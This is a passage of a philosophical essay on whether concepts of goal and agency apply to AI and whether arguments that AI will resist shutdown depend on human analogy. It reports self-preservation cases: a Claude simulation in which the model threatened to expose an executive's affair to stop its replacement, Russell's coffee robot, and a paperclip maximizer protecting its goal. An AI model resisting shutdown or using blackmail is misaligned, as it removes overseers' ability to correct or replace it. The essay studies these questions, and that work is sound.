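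The example of the car is a fair reply as far as steering goes, because one can predict where the car will turn without knowing who or what is driving. But a human driver who recognizes the man as his brother may brake, and one who runs out of petrol may get out and continue on foot. Predicting either requires knowing what the driver wants and believes. So calling the torpedo purposeful is harmless as long as one concludes only what follows from the fact that it corrects errors. Someone who draws conclusions that would follow only if it had desires is using "purposeful" in a different sense.

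The definition also leaves out purposes that people and animals plainly have. In *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959), the philosopher Israel Scheffler described a cat crouching at an empty mousehole. The cat is after a mouse, even though it cannot receive signals from an absent mouse or end up in any spatial relation to one.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett started from prediction instead of feedback. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, one calculates the move from the machine's electrical state and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one traces the program's instructions, assuming that it works as designed. From the intentional stance, one assumes that the computer wants to win and knows the rules and the position, then works out its best move. With a good chess program,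 only the intentional stance is practical, even for its programmers.

Dennett held that anything whose behavior we can predict reliably and in detail by attributing beliefs and goals to it is an intentional system, and that there is no further fact about whether it really has them. His definition includes people, animals and chess computers, and he was willing to include a thermostat, though with only a handful of beliefs, such as that the room is too cold. He excluded the lectern in a lecture hall. Saying that it believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there correctly predicts that it will not move, but we could predict that without attributing beliefs or wants to it.

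One objection is that a description is useful only to somebody, so whether a thing has goals may depend on who is looking. Dennett replied by imagining Martians who can predict every particle in a stockbroker's body and so do not need the intentional stance. They could predict exactly how the broker's fingers will move when he places an order, but they would not see that he could have placed the same order by telephone or by letter, with the same effect on the market. Dennett thought this pattern exists whether or not anybody uses it.

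Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, applies the idea to AI. He gives two definitions of agency, which he regards as essentially equivalent. On the first, a system has agency if it is useful to describe it as having beliefs, goals and other mental states. On the second, it has agency if it pursues coherent goals and adapts robustly as it does so, across many general environments. The chess computer meets only the first definition, because it is very useful to say that it wants to win, but it can do nothing outside chess. Ward notices such cases and says that people may be more inclined to ascribe agency to systems that adapt across many environments, which implies that agency depends on more than the usefulness of the description.

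### Scoring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox, Belardinelli and Everitt, 2024) proposes a numerical measure of how useful it is to treat a system as having a goal. The measure compares two ways of predicting the system's choices. One assumes that the system tends to choose what is best according to some utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. The other treats all the available options as equally likely. The more the utility function improves the prediction, the more goal-directed the system is with respect to that function.

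For a single choice among n options, the measure comes to this:

G = max over β of E[log₂ p_β(a)] + log₂ n, where p_β(a) = e^(βu(a)) / Σ_b e^(βu(b))

Here a is the option the system takes, and u(a) is its expected utility. The sum in the denominator runs over all n options, so the probabilities add up to 1. β measures how reliably the system is predicted to choose well. If β is 0, all options are equally likely, and if β is very large, the best option is almost certain. E is the average over what the system actually does, and "max over β" means using the β that predicts best. Random guessing would score −log₂ n, so adding log₂ n gives a system that chooses at random a score of zero.

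Suppose a thermostat can turn a heater on or off, and let u be 1 for the setting that brings the room closer to 20 degrees and 0 for the other. If the thermostat always picks the right setting, G is log₂ 2, or 1 bit, the maximum for two options. If the switch sticks and the thermostat is right only 80 percent of the time, the best predictor gives the right setting a probability of 0.8. Then G = 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 + 1, which is about 0.28 bits. A rock has only one option, so n is 1 and G is 0 for every utility function.

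These scores do not depend on whether anyone finds the prediction useful. MacDermott and colleagues have done something like what Frege did when he replaced people's ability to pair things with the existence of a relation.

But the result depends on which utility functions one tries. A heater jammed in the "on" position also gets a full bit if u is 1 whenever the heater is on. One can construct such a utility function for anything that always does the same thing in the same situation, by giving the highest utility to whatever it does. To get an informative score, one has to limit the choice, for example to utility functions that depend only on the temperature of the room.

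Having to specify a goal before measuring goal-directedness does not by itself make the measure subjective. Frege pointed out that "how many?" has no answer until one says whether to count cards or packs, and "how goal-directed?" similarly has no answer until one specifies the goal. Once the goal is specified, the answer does not depend on who asks. Human expectations can still influence which goals investigators think to test.

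However, restricting the utility functions does not deal with every case. In a room that is always too cold, the jammed heater does the same thing as a working thermostat, so the two get the same score even if u depends only on temperature. Telling them apart requires asking what they would do in other circumstances.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton and colleagues define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A policy is a rule that determines what a system does in each situation. The definition is causal, so one applies it by changing how the world responds to the system's actions and checking whether the policy changes as a result.

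A thermostat's policy is to switch a device on when the room is below 20 degrees and off when it is above. Now suppose someone replaces the heater with an air conditioner without touching the thermostat. If the thermostat were an agent with the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees, it would reverse its policy and switch the device on when the room is too warm. What actually happens is that the room falls to 19 degrees, the thermostat switches on the air conditioner, and the room gets colder still. The policy is the same as before, so the thermostat is not an agent. (The feedback has also turned from negative to positive, so the thermostat no longer corrects errors either.)

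The paper's example of a non-agent is a rock that happens to be the right size to reduce the flow of water through a pipe. If the pipe were wider, the rock would not grow, whereas a plumber who wanted to reduce the flow would look for a bigger rock.

Whether a system passes the test can depend on where one draws its boundary. If "on" had always meant cooling, the engineers who designed the thermostat would have wired it the other way round. So the thermostat together with its designers passes the test, although the thermostat alone does not. Similarly, a trained program may keep doing the same thing after training ends, however the world changes, but a developer who retrained it in the changed world would get a different policy. One therefore has to decide whether the training is part of the system before deciding whether the system is an agent.

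The test also needs a qualification about information. If someone swaps the hot and cold taps overnight, a person who has not heard about it will turn the wrong one in the morning but is no less an agent. Miehling and colleagues quote a wording that covers this case by asking what systems would do if they were aware of the change. "Aware" is a word for a mental state, but the definition needs only that information about the change can reach the system, as it does when the person feels cold water.

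It isn't enough for the policy to change in some way or other, though. A damaged machine may begin to behave differently, and nobody would call that adapting. Miehling and colleagues build the missing condition into what they call functional agency, which they base on the definition by Kenton and colleagues. A system has functional agency if it meets three conditions:

- Action generation: it can use information from its environment to generate actions in the direction of some objective.
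- Outcome model: it can represent how actions are related to outcomes.
- Adaptation: when those relations change, it can change its behavior so as to keep up or improve its performance.

A thermostat generates actions but has no outcome model and does not adapt, so it does not qualify. An autonomous car qualifies because it models how steering and braking affect its position and speed, and adapts its driving to conditions. Since the definition uses the word "objective", applying it still requires a way to determine what a system's objective is. If any objective is allowed, the problem of the jammed heater recurs.

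Miehling and colleagues treat functional agency as a matter of degree and rank a few examples. Humans rank highest on all three conditions. They have flexible knowledge, can imagine how things might have gone, and can revise how they learn. Language models get credit only for adapting to context, because a conversation does not change their parameters. Training does change them, so this rating also depends on where the boundary is drawn. Putting humans at the top helps readers, who know humans best, but the three conditions would be the same if no humans existed.

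They also say that functional agency is autonomy in means, not in ends. A system can have a lot of functional agency if it finds its own way to a goal set by somebody else. They note that the conditions for agency in AI research are generally much looser than those people apply to humans.

### Universal intelligence

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter went further than anyone else in removing human beings from a definition, although they began from what people had written about intelligence. They gathered some seventy informal definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. From what many of these had in common, they arrived at the statement that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they turned it into a formula:

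Υ(π) = Σ_{μ ∈ E} 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, which is simply a rule that gives a probability for each possible action after any history of observations and rewards.
- μ is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward is never more than 1.
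- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to receive in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the resulting measure of the agent's intelligence.

The agent's score is a weighted sum of its results in all these environments, with simpler environments counting for more. An environment whose shortest program has 10 bits counts 2^10, or 1,024, times as much as one whose shortest program has 20 bits. In principle, the formula applies to anything with an input and an output. An agent that always does the same thing gets a low score but not zero, since some environments reward that. Nobody can compute an agent's exact score, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program.

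This definition uses "goal" in an unusual way. The rewards come from the environment, so Legg and Hutter measure how well an agent does by each environment's standards, without asking whether the agent has goals of its own.

The formula's one arbitrary element is the choice of programming language, or more exactly of universal Turing machine (an idealized computer that can run any program). This choice changes K, the length of the shortest program, by at most a constant, because one can always add a translator to the front of a program. The constant is unimportant for some purposes, but a 20-bit translator can reduce an environment's weight by a factor of 2^20, which is more than a million.

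Jan Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that for any computable policy, some reference machine puts its score on this measure of intelligence arbitrarily close to the maximum. For an agent that never does anything, one can choose a machine on which a very short program produces an environment that rewards doing nothing and gives no further reward to any agent that ever does something else. Because its program is so short, that environment gets nearly all the weight, and the idle agent counts as among the most intelligent possible. AIXI, the ideal agent that Hutter had designed to do well across all computable environments, scores close to the minimum on a machine chosen to be unfavorable to it. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

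Requiring a natural machine would rule out the perverse ones, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural except that its short programs describe things that people find simple. Hume's Principle requires no choice of machine, so whether there are as many knives as plates doesn't depend on the programming language.

### Chollet's case for a human scope

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a useful measure of general intelligence has to specify a range of tasks, and that for now this should be the range humans can handle. He argued that human intelligence is itself general only within that range. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a page but much worse at finding the longest route, although the two problems are mathematically very similar.

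Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it has had, and how hard it is to generalize from that experience. He argued that one cannot compare a machine fairly with a person unless they have a common starting point. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, therefore assumes only some basic knowledge that psychologists think humans have at birth or acquire very early. This knowledge includes objects, simple geometry, counting, and the idea that some things are agents with goals. Chollet thus treats both number and goal-directedness as part of the human starting point.

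If he is right, a measure that covers every possible environment is not much use for comparing the systems people care about. This also matters for definitions of agency, since Ward speaks of "a range of general environments" and someone has to specify which ones. The thermostat does well in its own narrow range, and every known animal would fail in most of the environments in E.

Limiting a measurement to the human range doesn't make it an analogy. A clinical thermometer covers only temperatures that human bodies can have, but its reading for a dog is still the dog's temperature. Likewise, a program's score on tasks that Chollet selected with humans in mind is still a measurement of the program. The argument becomes analogical only if someone infers that a program with a human score will have other human traits, such as wanting to continue to exist, because people with such scores have them.

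### What follows about self-preservation

Purpose, as Rosenblueth and colleagues define it, does not imply self-preservation. Their chief example is a torpedo, which achieves its purpose by exploding, and its designers would consider it faulty if it steered away from the ship to save itself. Goal-directedness as MacDermott and colleagues measure it does not imply self-preservation either, because one can choose a utility function that is highest when the system has destroyed itself. A system that Kenton and colleagues would call an agent may adapt to every change in its surroundings and still give no weight to anything more than ten seconds ahead.

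In Legg and Hutter's definition, the agent's exchange with its environment includes no event that represents the agent's end. Martin, Everitt and Hutter added one in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), where death stops the exchange and the agent receives nothing more. They found that adding a constant to all the rewards can change the agent from suicidal to self-preserving.

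Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.3 each day and death is worth 0. Staying alive is then better than dying. A second agent has the same rewards, except that each day's is 1 lower. It receives −0.7 a day, so dying is better for it. If neither agent could affect how long it lived, subtracting 1 a day would not change which action is best, and the two would act alike. They could therefore be equally good at planning, and they differ over survival only because of how their rewards compare with receiving nothing.

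A definition that is easier to meet therefore supports fewer conclusions about the things that meet it. Conclusions about resisting interference depend on the fuller conditions people have in mind when they say that a person has a goal. A definition that drops those conditions covers many more things but no longer supports those conclusions.

A definition can restore some of this without mentioning humans. The condition for a persistent goal mentions them no more than "corrects errors" does, and Bostrom's reasoning about self-preservation applies much better to a system that meets it. But it takes more evidence to show that a system has a goal in this sense. Evidence that it plans, corrects its mistakes and adapts to changes would be enough for functional agency but not for a persistent goal.

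## The view that words for agency still require a human pattern

Even when the definition of a word for agency does not mention human beings, people may still have them in mind when they use the word. Some philosophers think this is unavoidable, because words such as "think" and "intend" make sense only when applied to something that behaves like a human being. Others grant that "goal" has a sense that fits machines, but argue that the case for AI resisting shutdown shifts to a richer sense that fits people. A more modest worry is that people see agents so readily that their impressions are poor evidence of agency. These three objections need separate answers, because one can accept the last and reject the first.

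### What behaves like a human being

The claim about meaning goes back to Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In section 281, Wittgenstein writes that one can say something sees, is deaf or has sensations only if it is a living human being or resembles or behaves like one. He is describing when these words can be applied, not reporting an empirical finding. Livengood and Sytsma, in *Empirical Investigations*, quote an earlier text in which he compares "Could a machine think?" with "Can a machine have toothache?" People feel inclined to answer that a machine can't have toothache, but not because anyone has examined many machines to find out.

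His reason concerns how words get a shared use. Suppose everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle", and nobody can look into anyone else's box. The boxes might contain different things, or nothing, and people could still go on using the word. So the contents cannot give the word its use. The same would be true of "pain" if it named something that each person knew only from the inside. People do share the behavior and the circumstances in which they teach the word and correct one another.

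One might reply that a stove is in pain if it has the same thing I have when I am in pain. Wittgenstein compares this to explaining "It is five o'clock on the sun" by saying that it is the same time there as here. This doesn't help until someone says what counts as the same time on the sun. Frege asked for a similar criterion for sameness of number, and Hume's Principle provided one. Someone who says that an AI system wants things just as people do has not yet said what counts as the same in the case of wanting.

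It is unclear how much this requirement excludes. Wittgenstein observes that it seems absurd to ascribe sensations to a stone, but that the difficulty vanishes when one looks at a wriggling fly. If a fly, which is not much like a person, is close enough for pain, then a system that makes plans, revises them when they fail and answers questions about them may be close enough for goals. Wittgenstein also says that when children pity their dolls, they use "pain" in a secondary sense, which depends on its use for living things. A critic who wants to exclude AI has to show that ascribing goals to it is like ascribing pain to a doll rather than to a fly, and section 281 does not settle that.

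Wittgenstein's view also doesn't make every ascription an argument from analogy. On this account, someone who sees a man writhing on the ground and says that he is in pain is not inferring a hidden state from their own case, which Wittgenstein thought would be an irresponsible generalization from a single case. Resemblance to human behavior is part of what makes the word applicable. So even if he is right about "goal", calling a robot's objective a goal need not be an inference from humans, although the word depends on a human pattern. As with scores on Chollet's test, the argument becomes analogical only if someone goes on to infer a further human trait.

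### Brains and parts of animals

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker applied section 281 to brain research in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003). Neuroscientists often write that the brain sees, believes or decides. Bennett and Hacker hold that such sentences are senseless, not merely false, because the whole animal sees and decides, not its brain. They call the mistake the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. Smit and Hacker explain in *Seven misconceptions about the mereological fallacy* that the mistake is not strictly a fallacy, because applying a word to the wrong subject is not an argument, but that it leads people to make invalid arguments.

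The philosopher John Searle objected that Bennett and Hacker confuse pain with the behavior that entitles us to say someone is in pain. Humphries, in *Do Brains Think?*, defends them on the grounds that they cannot think the two are identical, since they allow that an animal may be in pain without showing it, or show signs of pain without being in pain. Humphries takes an objection based on W. V. Quine more seriously. Bennett and Hacker need a sharp line between questions of meaning, which they leave to philosophers, and questions of fact, which they leave to scientists, and Quine denied that there is one. If he was right, scientists may change what "decide" means as they find out how deciding works, and nobody can rule out the result in advance as nonsense.

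The rule about parts has little bearing on AI, because the shutdown argument ascribes a goal to a whole system, such as a robot, and not to part of an animal. Bennett and Hacker separately object to describing computers in human terms. They say that a computer does not follow rules, and only produces the results that following them correctly would produce. That may be true, but a machine that only moves as someone guarding an off switch would move still keeps people away from the switch.

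### Figdor's case for literal use

The philosopher Carrie Figdor defends the scientists in *Pieces of Mind* (2018) with a view she calls Literalism. When biologists state as a fact that neurons predict or that fruit flies decide, she thinks they are best interpreted as speaking literally, using the words for the same capacities that humans have. The statements may still turn out to be false.

Figdor, in *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, a blog post about the book, grants that people learn about minds from the human case but denies that this makes humans the standard. People first understood vision from their own eyes, but a mantis shrimp really sees even though its visual system is very different. In the book she also uses the example of gold, which people originally picked out by how it looked. Chemists then discovered its atomic number, which made the word's reference more precise.

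Mathematical models are supposed to do for "decide" what atomic number did for "gold". One of her main examples is the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists developed to explain how people choose between two options. A quantity that represents the evidence starts at 0. It drifts towards the right answer at an average speed v, while random noise of size s pushes it back and forth. The choice happens when the quantity reaches either a, the threshold for the right answer, or −a, the threshold for the wrong one. From this one can derive:

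P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av/s²))

average time to decide = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1. Let a and s both be 1. For an easy choice with v = 1, the model predicts about 88 percent accuracy and an average decision time of 0.76 units. If the evidence is half as strong, so that v = 0.5, accuracy falls to 73 percent and the average time rises to 0.92 units. Harder choices are slower and less accurate. Researchers found the same pattern in fruit flies that had to tell apart two concentrations of an odor. They used the model, whose formulas do not refer to human beings, to compare ordinary flies with flies carrying a mutation in the FoxP gene.

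García Rodríguez (2020), in *Cognition beyond the human domain*, objects that Figdor's reasoning follows the pattern of an argument from analogy. She starts from a model that describes a person's own decisions and infers that the same process occurs in others whose behavior fits it. He thinks we can use such an inference to identify the process at work in something that makes decisions, but not to establish that it makes decisions. He imagines the last human being unknowingly living among automata that look and behave like people. The simplest explanation of their behavior would be that they have minds, but this would be false. He also quotes Figdor's remark that the fly study "did not aim to show that fruit flies make decisions".

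A simpler example raises the same problem for her. The drift-diffusion equation also describes a speck of dust in a slow current between two walls, jostled by water molecules until it touches a wall. If the current is weaker, the speck takes longer and ends up at the upstream wall more often, but nobody would say that it decides. So fitting the model is not enough to show that a system decides. One could add the condition that the drifting quantity must carry information about the options and control what the system does next. A fly's nervous system plausibly meets this condition, unlike the speck, and the condition still makes no reference to humans.

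The rival Figdor takes most seriously is the Technical view, which holds that "decide" has come to refer to something different, and lesser, when scientists apply it to flies. In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, Figdor replies that its defenders have no principled reason to treat the human version as the full one. Doing so is like calling a mantis shrimp's vision inferior to ours because it is different. But a review of *Pieces of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that she leaves out the possibility that the animal's capacity could be similar to the human one, and just as fully cognitive, without being the same. *What do plants and bacteria want?* (2020), a commentary on the book, argues for a more deflationary reading, in which most of these uses extend senses the words already had, possibly senses that concern only behavior. A gardener who says that a bean plant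 is looking for light may mean just that it grows towards the window.

The reviewer also gives echolocation as an example of a psychological concept that did not start with humans. Donald Griffin discovered it in bats, and at first people thought that humans could not do it. There is now some evidence that they can, though in a different way.

Figdor makes a good case that these words need not always require a resemblance to humans. She adds that they are currently restricted to living things for empirical reasons, and that advances in AI may end this restriction. But even if she is right, the limit that applied to the purposeful torpedo applies here too. If "decide" refers to gathering evidence up to a threshold, we can infer that a fly takes longer over harder choices, but not that it regrets bad ones.

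### A chess program's goal

The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that "goal" applies to machines in a loose sense, but he rejects the shutdown argument. His paper with Friederich on natural selection treated instrumental convergence as outside its scope. He discusses it in *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die*, an essay for Human Progress named after the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills members of its crew to avoid disconnection. Boudry thinks the argument for instrumental convergence relies on an ambiguity in the word "goal".

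A chess program chooses the moves that give it the best chance of winning, and it helps to take the intentional stance and think of it as wanting to win. But its goal covers one game, or perhaps one move, whereas human goals persist from one context to another. Boudry, like Zador and LeCun, explains this by natural selection, since people's ancestors had to stay alive to pursue nearly all the aims that helped them reproduce, such as status, food and friendship. Although "you can’t checkmate if you’re unplugged," as Boudry puts it, no chess program resists being switched off just before it delivers mate.

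This is a charge of equivocation, which means using a word in two senses within one argument. It applies to the short conversational version of the shutdown argument, where the first premise requires only the kind of goal a chess program has, but the second requires the kind a human has.

Boudry is right about the ambiguity, but the chess program is not a very good example of it. The program can only output chess moves, and its model of the world includes the board but not the plug. Even if it wanted to win as badly as any human champion, it could not resist being unplugged. So we cannot tell whether it doesn't resist because its goal is limited or because its model of the world is. A system whose model included its off switch, and which could block the switch but still let people use it, would be better evidence.

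A goal that ends with its task can still give a system a reason to resist being shut down, as Russell showed with his coffee robot. A chess program whose model of the world included its plug, and which counted an unfinished game as a loss, would have the same reason to resist until the game ended. Boudry's example deals with this problem less well than his recommendation that designers should make every goal conditional, so that the system pursues it only while running and always subject to further instructions.

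He also suggests a rule that any resistance sets the system's reward to zero. This would work only if the system could otherwise expect more than zero. If its rewards were mostly negative, the rule would give it a reason to resist.

Boudry extends his point to language models, which he describes as indifferent to being shut down. He discusses a simulation in which Anthropic's model Claude played an email agent at a fictional company and threatened to reveal an executive's affair unless he called off its replacement. In his view, Claude was continuing a kind of story common in its training data, and the setup strongly steered it towards blackmail. If he is right, the threat is no evidence of a persistent goal, but it also follows that a system can act to prevent its shutdown without having one. Boudry calls the capacity to emulate such behavior a genuine concern, so his criticism removes one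 argument for expecting AI systems to resist shutdown but leaves open whether they will.

### Trait clusters

The ambiguity in "goal" is easy to miss because planning and persistence reliably occur together in people. Speakers can usually infer one from the other, so they have had little need to distinguish them.

Memory is a case where a cluster turned out to have separable parts. People who have learned a skill can usually remember practicing it. In 1953 surgeons removed parts of the brain of Henry Molaison, known in the literature as H.M., to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards he could form almost no new memories of events. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he did not remember having done it before. Inferring that someone remembers learning a task because they have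 learned it works for nearly everyone, but it would have been wrong about Molaison.

Whether an inference within a cluster carries over to AI depends on why the traits go together. Planning might require persistence, in which case any good planner would have persistent goals. Alternatively, something else in people may produce both. People will need food tomorrow as well as today, which gives them a reason to plan and to return to unfinished tasks. A system without such needs might plan without persisting. Observing more people does not help decide between these explanations, because they all need food. Deciding requires studying planners without such needs, or showing from the nature of planning that it cannot work without persistence.

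Critics also sometimes lump together traits that need to be separated. Boudry quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who denies that intelligence must produce conquerors and jokes that women are a highly advanced form of intelligence without this defect. Boudry adds in a footnote that women, too, have an instinct for self-preservation. So the example counts against a link between intelligence and domination, but not against one between intelligence and self-preservation.

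### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, find a similar ambiguity in "intelligence". They reconstruct the standard argument that AI threatens human existence as having two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be.

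Müller and Cannon think the premise about losing control concerns general intelligence, meaning the whole range of human cognitive abilities at a higher level, while the orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. They say each premise is true in its own sense of "intelligence", but the argument is invalid because the two senses differ.

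They argue that using one sense of "intelligence" throughout does not help. People with general intelligence can reflect on their goals and change them, so we would expect a superintelligent system to do the same, and perhaps give up a destructive goal. A system with purely instrumental intelligence seems too narrow to be dangerous. A chess program optimizes within a fixed frame, whereas an adult playing a small child can step outside the game and decide to let the child win. The program would have to step outside its frame to threaten anyone, because it would need to think about things like electricity and off switches.

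Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary super-powerful Go program. Those who warn about AI suppose that the program could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon see no reason why it should be capable of the first thought but not the second.

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that there is a reason, which is that being able to consider a thought differs from concluding that it is true. Greater intelligence makes it harder to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because it isn't. The Go program could consider whether anything is more important than winning, but if "important" means "important for winning at Go", it would correctly conclude that nothing is. Häggström recognizes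 that his argument holds only if no objective standard of importance would move the program, and he leaves that question partly open.

His distinction also shows where Müller and Cannon rely on the human cluster. If superintelligence by definition exceeds human abilities in nearly every domain, it includes the ability to reflect on goals. But whether such a system would revise its goals is a further question. To the suggestion that it might be unable or unwilling to, Müller and Cannon answer that humans do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. This is evidence about humans. Critics of AI risk can use a hidden analogy as easily as its proponents, here to argue that a very intelligent system would become more reasonable about what it wants. (Häggström briefly uses the human case as well, to suggest that a superintelligent system might reflect on its goals more than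 people do, but he labels this anthropomorphic reasoning.)

### Persistence as a premise

A defender of the shutdown argument can answer the charge of equivocation by adding an explicit premise that the system has a persistent goal. "Goal" then means the same thing throughout, and the argument no longer relies on readers to assume the goal persists because of what they know about people. But the defender then has to give reasons for the new premise.

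Häggström gives a reason why a system would keep a goal it already has. Suppose an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible considers whether to care about ecosystems instead. Its only criterion for choosing between the goals is the number of paperclips. Switching would usually lead to fewer paperclips, so the AI would usually keep its goal. In one of the exceptions he describes, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the paperclip maximizer and every paperclip it finds, but promises to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the maximizer adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. Changing its goal would then lead to more paperclips.

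The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent system could not simply see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, its goal had always been to maximize paperclips only until it found something worthier. This answer protects the argument by making it partly a matter of definition, but it leaves open how likely a real system is to have an unconditional goal.

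The argument also assumes that the system's goal covers paperclips made in the future. By the same reasoning, a chess program whose goal covered only the present game would have no reason to keep that goal once the game was over. So Häggström shows that a persistent goal tends to be stable, but not that a capable system will have one.

Developers also have an incentive to build systems that resume work after an interruption, because someone who gives a system a year-long task with maintenance breaks wants it to carry on after each break. But a system can carry on without having tried to avoid the break, just as a night-shift nurse can take up a list of unfinished jobs without having objected to the shift change. If a system expects to be restarted and to continue where it left off, an interruption may set back its goal very little. Long tasks therefore give more reason to expect that AI systems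 will return to their work than that they will prevent people from stopping it.

Boudry concludes that a robust drive for self-preservation arises only under specific conditions, and a careful proponent of the shutdown argument can agree. His advice to give systems only conditional goals is sensible, but designers may not follow it, and their training methods may fail to produce such goals.

### Seeing agents too readily

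The worry about human judgment has experimental support. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a short silent film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens and closes like a door. They asked 34 students to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. The others described living beings, usually people, and many told a story in which the large triangle was a bully who fought the small one and chased the disc. Heider and Simmel asked a second group to interpret the movements as actions of persons, so the first group's answers are better evidence of what people see without prompting.

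In *On Seeing Human* (2007), the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed an explanation of when people see human qualities in nonhuman things. People learn about human beings earlier than about any other kind of agent, and know more about them, so this knowledge comes to mind first. They may then correct their first impression if they know something about how the thing works. The wish to understand and predict one's surroundings makes the human interpretation more attractive, especially when a thing behaves unpredictably. The wish for company does too, so lonely people should be more inclined to see human qualities in pets and gadgets. A brain-imaging study by Spunt, Meyer and Lieberman, described in Conscious Entities' *The stance scanned* (2015), provides evidence that the resting brain is prepared to spot intentions.

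All this affects how much an impression of agency is worth as evidence. Suppose that 20 percent of the things in some collection have goals, that people see a goal in 95 percent of the things that have one, and that they also see one in 60 percent of the things that do not. Out of 100 things, people will then see goals in 19 that have them and in 48 that do not. If someone sees a goal in one of these things, the chance that it is there is 19 out of 67, or about 28 percent. The impression has raised the probability from 20 percent, but not by much. (The figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for AI systems.)

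Such a weak impression is a good reason to check an ascription, but not to think it false. The tendency that leads students to see a bully in a triangle also leads them to see one in a playground, where they are often right. People may also make the opposite mistake and overlook an agent that moves slowly or has no face. Figdor recalls that Anthony Trewavas, an early champion of plant intelligence, found that his greatest obstacle was resistance to the idea that plants behave. An AI system that pursued an objective through thousands of small changes to a database might be just as hard to recognize as an agent.

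The way Heider and Simmel made the film shows that the large triangle has no goal. They moved cut-out shapes and photographed them one frame at a time. If someone erased the small triangle from every frame, the large one would still move as if attacking it.

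## The view that it depends on which human features remain

On the third position, the human origin of "goal" matters to an argument about AI only at the steps that need a humanlike feature. An argument needs a feature if its conclusion no longer follows when the feature is left out. Someone who extends such an argument from people to machines can show that machines have the needed feature, or that they have another feature that supports the same conclusion. Otherwise the extension relies only on the resemblance between machines and people, which makes it an argument from analogy.

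Researchers in the theory of computation, the philosophy of language and evolutionary biology have extended concepts that were modeled on people. These cases are easier to judge than the case of "goal", because one can usually identify the step where the human feature mattered.

### Turing's clerk

When Alan Turing wrote *On Computable Numbers* in 1936, a computer was a person who did calculations for a living. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains that his thesis about what is computable was about what such clerks can do. It concerns effective methods, which meet four conditions:

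- The method consists of a finite number of exact instructions.
- If someone follows them without error, they get the result in a finite number of steps.
- A human being can do this, at least in principle, with nothing but paper and pencil.
- It takes no insight or ingenuity.

Turing asked what a clerk who follows such a method can do in a single step. He imagined paper divided into squares, each holding at most one symbol. He argued that there can be only finitely many different symbols, because if there were infinitely many, some would be too similar to tell apart. The clerk can also take in only a limited number of squares at once. For example, nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. Only finitely many "states of mind" affect what the clerk does next. Nayebi (2012), in *Practical Intractability*, quotes Turing's remark that "human memory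 is necessarily limited".

A Turing machine keeps these limits and drops everything else about the clerk. It has a tape of squares, a finite stock of symbols and a finite number of states. At each step it reads the symbol on one square. That symbol and the machine's current state determine what it writes, which way it moves and what state it enters next. Turing also showed that a written note could replace the clerk's state of mind. The clerk could stop after any step, forget everything and continue later if he had left himself a note explaining how.

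One can prove things about these machines without mentioning clerks. The best-known example, in its modern form, is that no Turing machine can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program would eventually stop. If a machine H could do this, one could build a machine D that takes a program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. D then runs forever if the program would stop, and stops if the program would run forever. When D is given its own text, it stops if and only if it does not stop. This is impossible, so H cannot exist.

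But Turing had set out to answer a question about people. In 1928 the mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had described the main problem of mathematical logic as finding an effective method for deciding whether any given formula of a certain logical system is provable. Turing proved that no Turing machine can decide this for every formula. The conclusion that no clerk can either depends on his thesis that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a clerk can calculate by rote. The argument for that thesis relies heavily on limits on human eyesight and memory, but it contains no analogy because its conclusion is also about humans.

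Alonzo Church had reached an equivalent result a few months earlier, but he presented his version of the thesis as a definition of "effectively calculable". Emil Post objected that this "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". Likewise, someone who makes persistence part of the definition of "goal" still has to check whether a given system meets that condition.

### Gandy's machines

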